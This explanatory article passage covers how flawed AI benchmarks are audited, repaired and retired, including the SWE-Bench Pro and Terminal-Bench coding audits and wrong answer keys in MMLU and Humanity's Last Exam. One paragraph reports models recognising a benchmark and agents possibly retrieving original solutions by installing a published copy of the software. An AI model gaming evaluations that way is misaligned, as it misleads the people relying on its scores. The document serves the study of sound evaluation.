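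People still have to decide which requirements the tests can check when the request doesn't state them. Snorkel AI allows two kinds. The first is an established practice in the project that affects how the software works, such as using the project's existing login system. The second is good practice with no defensible alternative, such as limiting how many results a page returns when there could be 20 million. These rules are sensible, but engineers will sometimes disagree about what is defensible, just as maintainers might disagree about what counts as a "blocker" in FrontierCode 2.0.

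The checks on the benchmark go beyond reading the tests. The original solution has to pass repeatedly, and an empty one has to fail. In July, no model had fully met the standard on about half of the tasks, which could have meant that those tasks were broken. The researchers therefore wrote a version of each task with much more guidance, and models solved all but about five. This shows that the work is possible, but not that the short version is fair, because the guidance removes the ambiguity that might make it unfair.

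Scoring this way is slower and more expensive, and the same solution can get different results on different runs. A model also grades code quality, and that standard has a large effect on scores. On a later leaderboard from Snorkel AI, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 39.3% on the full standard and 61.8% on the basic one. Realistic tasks also don't prevent cheating. Claude Fable 5 showed signs of recognising the benchmark about three times as often as Claude Opus 4.8, and an agent that can't reach GitHub may still be able to find the original solution by installing a published copy of the software.

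How much information a product team should give an assistant in a test depends on what the team wants to learn. A shop could give its assistant the full refund policy to test whether it can follow rules, or only a customer's vague complaint to test whether it can work out which rule applies. It would be a mistake to give the assistant only the complaint and then score it against details that appear only in the full policy.

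### Audit records, repair and retirement

After the July audit, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro that it had made five months earlier. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" to avoid such reversals. Anyone who publishes a score would also publish the results of any audit, the unstated requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on the tasks that passed the audit. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks, which outsiders can't check.

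In 2024 OpenAI released the developers' ratings for every task they had screened, so anyone could examine or dispute a decision. For its 2026 audits it published totals and examples but, as Ganhotra points out, not the label for each task. Other developers therefore can't rescore their models on the 482 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the engineers didn't call broken, or check whether the broken ones favoured a particular company. Both audits covered public tasks, so the risk of leaking information about private tests isn't a good reason to withhold the labels.

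With a task-by-task record, a benchmark's owners can also repair it. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, nearly the same share as in SWE-Bench Pro. One task's instructions specified a query in one database language, but its tests required another. Terminal-Bench (2026) released corrected versions of all 28 and described the changes. Eleven of the corrections drew on work by Z.AI, an AI company that used the benchmark. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed (a correlation of 0.958). Repairing the benchmark was clearly better than retiring it, since it became fairer and its earlier rankings still held up.

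Repairing a test doesn't undo contamination, because a model that has learned the solution can still reproduce it. Repairs also help less when models have nearly reached the limit of what a benchmark can measure. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the best model was failing 19.1% of the tasks, and at least 16.4% of the tasks were flawed. Flawed tasks could therefore have caused most of the remaining failures, and a higher score might only have meant that a model was better at guessing hidden requirements. A team can compare the failure rate with the rate of known flaws in its own dataset. If those flaws could explain most of the failures, the score is no longer a good reason to prefer one model to another.

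Retiring a benchmark makes it harder to compare new models with old ones, so it helps to run it alongside its replacement for a while first. The replacement needs an audit too. DeepSWE avoids several of the problems with recycled repairs. According to Epoch AI, its 113 tasks are new, their solutions have never been added to the public projects, and its handwritten tests check what the software does, not how the programmer built it. But its tests' reported error rates, 0.3% for wrong solutions and 1.1% for correct ones, come from Datacurve, the company that made DeepSWE, and are based on a sample of only 30 tasks.

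## How are wrong answer keys found, and how much do they matter?

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the flaws that broke the coding benchmarks, because scoring them requires only an answer key with the right letter for each question. But keys contain errors too, and some are introduced when the answers are copied. MMLU consists of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, which university students helped collect from free online sources. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes copying errors in which, for example, the source gives the answer as B but MMLU lists C. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar risk in turning 15 years of Taiwan's national exams into a benchmark. The official keys are grids in PDF files, and software that misreads a grid by one cell gives every question the answer to the question next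 to it. The team caught this by checking individual questions by hand.

### Four checks

| Check | Reason for suspicion | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Experts answer the questions again | Their answer differs from the key | Errors outside the experts' own fields |
| People review questions that strong models get wrong | The model's answer looks right | Wrong keys that the model happens to match |
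| Several models answer the questions | They all choose the same option, and it isn't the one in the key | Wrong keys on which the models disagree |
| Software analyses many models' results | Better models fail the question more often | Questions that every model answers in the same way |

The most direct check is to have experts answer the questions again. They shouldn't see the key first, because a wrong answer with a plausible explanation is easy to accept. GPQA Diamond includes a question only if two independent experts both answered it correctly, according to Land and Bikel. For MMLU, the main human audit is MMLU-Redux, in which experts relabelled questions and flagged wrong keys and ambiguous questions. At five minutes a question, one person would need about 1,170 hours to check all of MMLU, and nobody is an expert in all its subjects. Teams therefore use models to decide which questions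 people should read.

### Twelve models against MMLU

In a preprint of December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that on 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same option, which differed from the key. The researchers resolved 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in all of them. The models' answer was right in 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other, experts chose a different option from the models.

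One disputed question asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right, because GDP counts only what a country produces. The purchase raises consumer spending and lowers net exports by the same amount, so GDP doesn't change.

Agreement among the models was very good evidence of a wrong key, but it missed most of the errors that people had already found. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among these questions, and all 12 models disagreed with the original key on only 34 of them, partly because a single dissenting model prevents a flag. If each model independently had a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, all 12 would be right only 54% of the time (0.95¹²). A team could flag questions on which ten of the 12 models agree, which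 would catch more errors but give people more questions to read.

The experts missed errors too, since 29 of the 63 wrong keys that the models found were not among those the experts had found. The overlap between the two audits gives a rough estimate of the total number of wrong keys. The models found 34 of the experts' 85, or 40%. If they find the same share of all wrong keys, their 63 suggest a total of about 158, or 2.9% of the questions. The true number may be higher, because the errors that experts notice most easily are probably also the ones on which models agree.

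### When better models do worse

Exam designers have long used statistics to find faulty questions. In item response theory, the chance of a correct answer depends on the ability of whoever is answering and on two properties of the question:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty has an 88% chance and a model one unit below has a 12% chance.

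If a is −2, these figures swap, and the weaker model is far more likely to get the mark. A wrong key can easily cause this, because strong models choose the right option and lose the mark, while weak models guess and sometimes pick the option in the key. But negative discrimination can also mean that the question is ambiguous, or that it has a tempting wrong option that only a fairly knowledgeable model would consider.

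A simpler way to measure discrimination is to correlate models' results on one question with their scores on all the others. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) did this for 66 models on 567 MMLU questions and found some questions that models with higher scores on the rest failed more often. MMLU-Pro, which experts had reviewed, had far fewer questions with low or negative discrimination, but still had some.

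Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, show why such questions are a problem for any benchmark that reports an average. If the average captures everything the benchmark measures about a model's ability, better models must be at least slightly more likely to answer each question correctly. They used three related statistics to flag suspicious questions in nine benchmarks. In the best result, experts confirmed clear flaws in 84% of the questions they inspected. The method can also flag sound questions if a benchmark mixes several abilities. For instance, in a test that is mostly arithmetic with a little medicine, a medical question could have negative discrimination because the models best at arithmetic know less medicine.

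In their May 2026 audit, Land and Bikel used a version of the formula with two more parameters:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, such as 25% for a guess among four options. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely strong model matches it. Land and Bikel allowed only positive values of a, so they looked for negative discrimination by fitting each question twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0. If 0 fitted better, stronger models were more likely to contradict the key, and they listed the question for review.

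They applied this to 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, and flagged 874 questions. About 81% of these had a wrong label or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged questions. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding those with no clear best answer, 95% had a wrong label. However, GPT-5.4 classified the labels as wrong, using other strong models' judgements. People checked only some of the top flags, so a mistake common to strong models could have counted as a success for the method.

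Most of the benefit can be had without the full formula. Ranking questions by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key was 91.5% accurate for the top 200. The formula also needs many models. When Land and Bikel reduced the panel to seven, accuracy for the 100 most suspicious questions fell from 98% to 71%, slightly worse than counting disagreements. They also had to set aside 1,685 questions to which nearly all the models gave the same answer, because these can't distinguish strong models from weak ones. The wrong keys that Yue and Vance found would be in this group.

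Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, tried a cheaper method that uses three small models. Song and Park replaced the options marked wrong with city names, which should make the marked answer obvious, and flagged questions that the models still got wrong. This could expose garbled questions, but it probably misses many wrong keys, because an incorrect diagnosis marked as correct still looks like a better answer than "Toronto".

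### Humanity's Last Exam

Wrong keys are especially common when a team deliberately collects questions that models fail. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, organised Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how they made it. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question made the final set could also become a co-author of the paper.

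Before a question for Humanity's Last Exam could go to human reviewers, several leading models had to fail it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions met this condition. Reviewers with graduate degrees then suggested improvements, and in a second round, organisers and reviewers chose the best questions. The first public version had 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results*. Readers could report errors until March 21, 2025, and the organisers settled on the final 2,500 questions on April 3, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*.

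Testing the questions on models removed easy ones but let wrong keys through. If a contributor recorded the wrong answer, a model that answered correctly appeared to fail, and the question went forward. Suppose 4% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of these passed. They would make up 2,800 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or about 22%. The real numbers are unknown, and some attempts were probably revisions of the same question, but even a low error rate among contributors could have left reviewers with many wrong keys to find.

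Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam weren't well placed to find wrong answer keys because they didn't have to verify a question's full explanation if doing so would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, pointed to this rule in its 2025 audit of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. It used its own agent and independent experts to check the 321 questions without images. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about half, while the rest depended on interpretation.

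The forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) reproduces some of FutureHouse's examples. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the recorded answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson, that it would probably be a solid, and that researchers don't count it as part of the Earth's matter. Another question asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment, and the recorded answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US standard to mean that the hour applies to vials and that staff should use an ampule immediately. A misleading slide in an online presentation may have caused the error. AI research tools often repeat it, and a model that does so is marked correct because its answer matches the contributor's.

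The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed, so much of the gap between the two audits may come from the counting rule. The organisers also compared their rate to the ordinary disagreement among doctors on complex topics, but this is a weak defence because their own rules required questions to have unambiguous answers.

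FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that people and its software had validated. Artificial Analysis now lists the full exam as a legacy test and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index. The errors matter more as models improve from the 2.7% that GPT-4o scored when the exam was new. If 18% of a subject's keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only about 82%.

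### False alarms and shared mistakes

Some automatic checks for wrong answer keys produce mostly false alarms. Taiwan's examiners reuse questions, so Huang and colleagues could compare the official keys for 31,312 groups of repeated questions. The keys appeared to conflict in 27 groups, but only two of the conflicts were real. Fourteen involved a figure that was missing from the extracted text, so questions with the same words could have different answers. In nine, the answers differed only in spacing or punctuation. One set of options had changed between exams, and one question referred to a case description printed elsewhere.

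A poorly designed check can do even worse. When the team first examined another Taiwanese dataset, it compared the answer letters and found 322 conflicts. The exams print the options in different orders, so the same answer can be B one year and D the next. When the team compared the text of the answers instead, it found one real conflict.

Matching keys don't prove an answer is right, since the examiners could have repeated an error. Problems that software misses are also harder to notice than false alarms. Huang and colleagues' software removed 6,113 questions that depended on a figure, and the team thought it had solved the problem. A later review of all 148 subjects found 2,180 more unusable questions, most of which also depended on a figure.

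Comparing models can fail in a more worrying way, because models trained on similar texts can learn the same mistake. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions for which an official text and its later correction give different answers. When a model committed to one version, it chose the uncorrected one 45% of the time. On three questions, all five models chose the uncorrected version. One of these was about a safety test for plastics that touch food. The models answered that the test isn't mandatory, as in the original regulation, but the corrected text makes it mandatory.

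If that question were in a benchmark and the key followed the original text, all five models would match the key, and comparing their answers would not reveal the error. They would all contradict a key that followed the correction, and a team that trusted the models would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Adding more models wouldn't help if they had learned from the same uncorrected text.

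Agreement is also weaker evidence on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions for which all eight candidate answers agreed. The unanimous answer was wrong 13% of the time on MedQA, which is drawn from the US medical licensing exam, and 79% of the time on MedXpertQA, a much harder set. In some of these cases the answer may have been right and the key wrong, but wrong keys are very unlikely to explain most of the 79%.

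Unanimous disagreement with the key is a more reliable sign of an error when the test is easy for the models. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has 20 wrong keys, and the models unanimously oppose eight of them. If the test is easy for the models, they might share a mistake on only one of the other 980 questions, so eight of the nine flags would be correct. If it is hard, they might share a mistake on 50, and only eight of the 58 flags would be correct. MMLU is easy for today's leading models, which probably explains why Yue and Vance's flags were so accurate. The same method could do badly on a harder test such as Humanity's Last Exam.

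### Do wrong keys change the conclusions?

Wrong keys always make scores less accurate, but they don't necessarily change which model comes first. If a share e of the keys is wrong and no model ever matches a wrong key, then, on average,

measured score = (1 − e) × true score

If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score 85.5% and 76%. Both scores are too low, but they still rank the models correctly.

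In *From Small to Large*, an audit from November 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 612 of the answer keys and ended up with 125 flagged questions. These included 65 of the 107 questions that all 12 main models had missed, but none of 60 that all 12 had solved. Removing the 125 questions raised the models' scores by two to three points and changed the ranking only by swapping two models.

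Removing questions that most models fail will raise scores even if every key is right, so the higher scores don't show that the keys were wrong. The best model scored 88.3% on the full set, and if it had failed all 125 flagged questions, removing them would have raised its score to 92%. Claude, which did the auditing, is also a language model, so it may have shared the tested models' mistakes. The finding about the ranking is more secure. The order hardly changed without these questions, so it makes little difference to the ranking whether Claude or the original key was right about them.

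A difference of two or three percentage points can matter when someone compares a score with a fixed standard. On PubMedQA, one of the four benchmarks, the best model scored 81.6% and the human experts 78%. Correcting the answer key could noticeably widen or narrow that gap, because the experts' answers would need rescoring too.

Wrong keys can also reverse a ranking when models score close together. Truong and colleagues report that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, are invalid. Before the benchmark was revised, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom among the models they compared, and afterwards it ranked second.

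Wrong answer keys can make a better model score lower than a worse one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong. Model A correctly answers 940 of the 950 questions with correct keys and all 50 of the questions with wrong keys, but those 50 answers are marked wrong, so it scores 94%. Model B correctly answers only 925 of the 950, but it gives the same wrong answer as the key on 20 of the other 50, so it scores 94.5%. B might match the wrong keys because it makes the same reasoning errors as the person who wrote them, or because it saw them in training.

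Agreement with wrong keys can be a sign of contamination. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model built to score other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the labels that their method considered wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. The cause could be contamination or training that fitted the benchmark too closely, and the results alone can't show which.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that rankings are the most useful thing benchmarks produce. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he points out that image-recognition models kept much the same order from one dataset to another, while their accuracy changed a lot. This held even for a dataset of noisy web images that researchers designed to be as different as possible from ImageNet. The institute's *Science of Machine Learning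 Benchmarks* adds that when annotators are unreliable, collecting one label per case is best for comparing models. On this view, a team that can collect 3,000 judgements should label 3,000 cases once rather than 1,000 cases three times.

Hardt doesn't think language model rankings are as stable. Models differ in how well their training has prepared them for a test, and many benchmarks combine scores from very different tasks. Adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the best ones. The advice to collect one label per example also suits ranking models better than measuring a model's error rate.

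The method used to extract a model's answer can cause more error than the key. On one civics subject in OpenTWBench, the same model scored 20.8% when software searched its reply for a letter and 93.9% when it had to put its answer in a marked box.

A team that only wants to know which of two models is better can skip most of the checking. Experts need to check only the keys to questions that the two models answered differently, including those where both answers were marked wrong, because one of them may be right.
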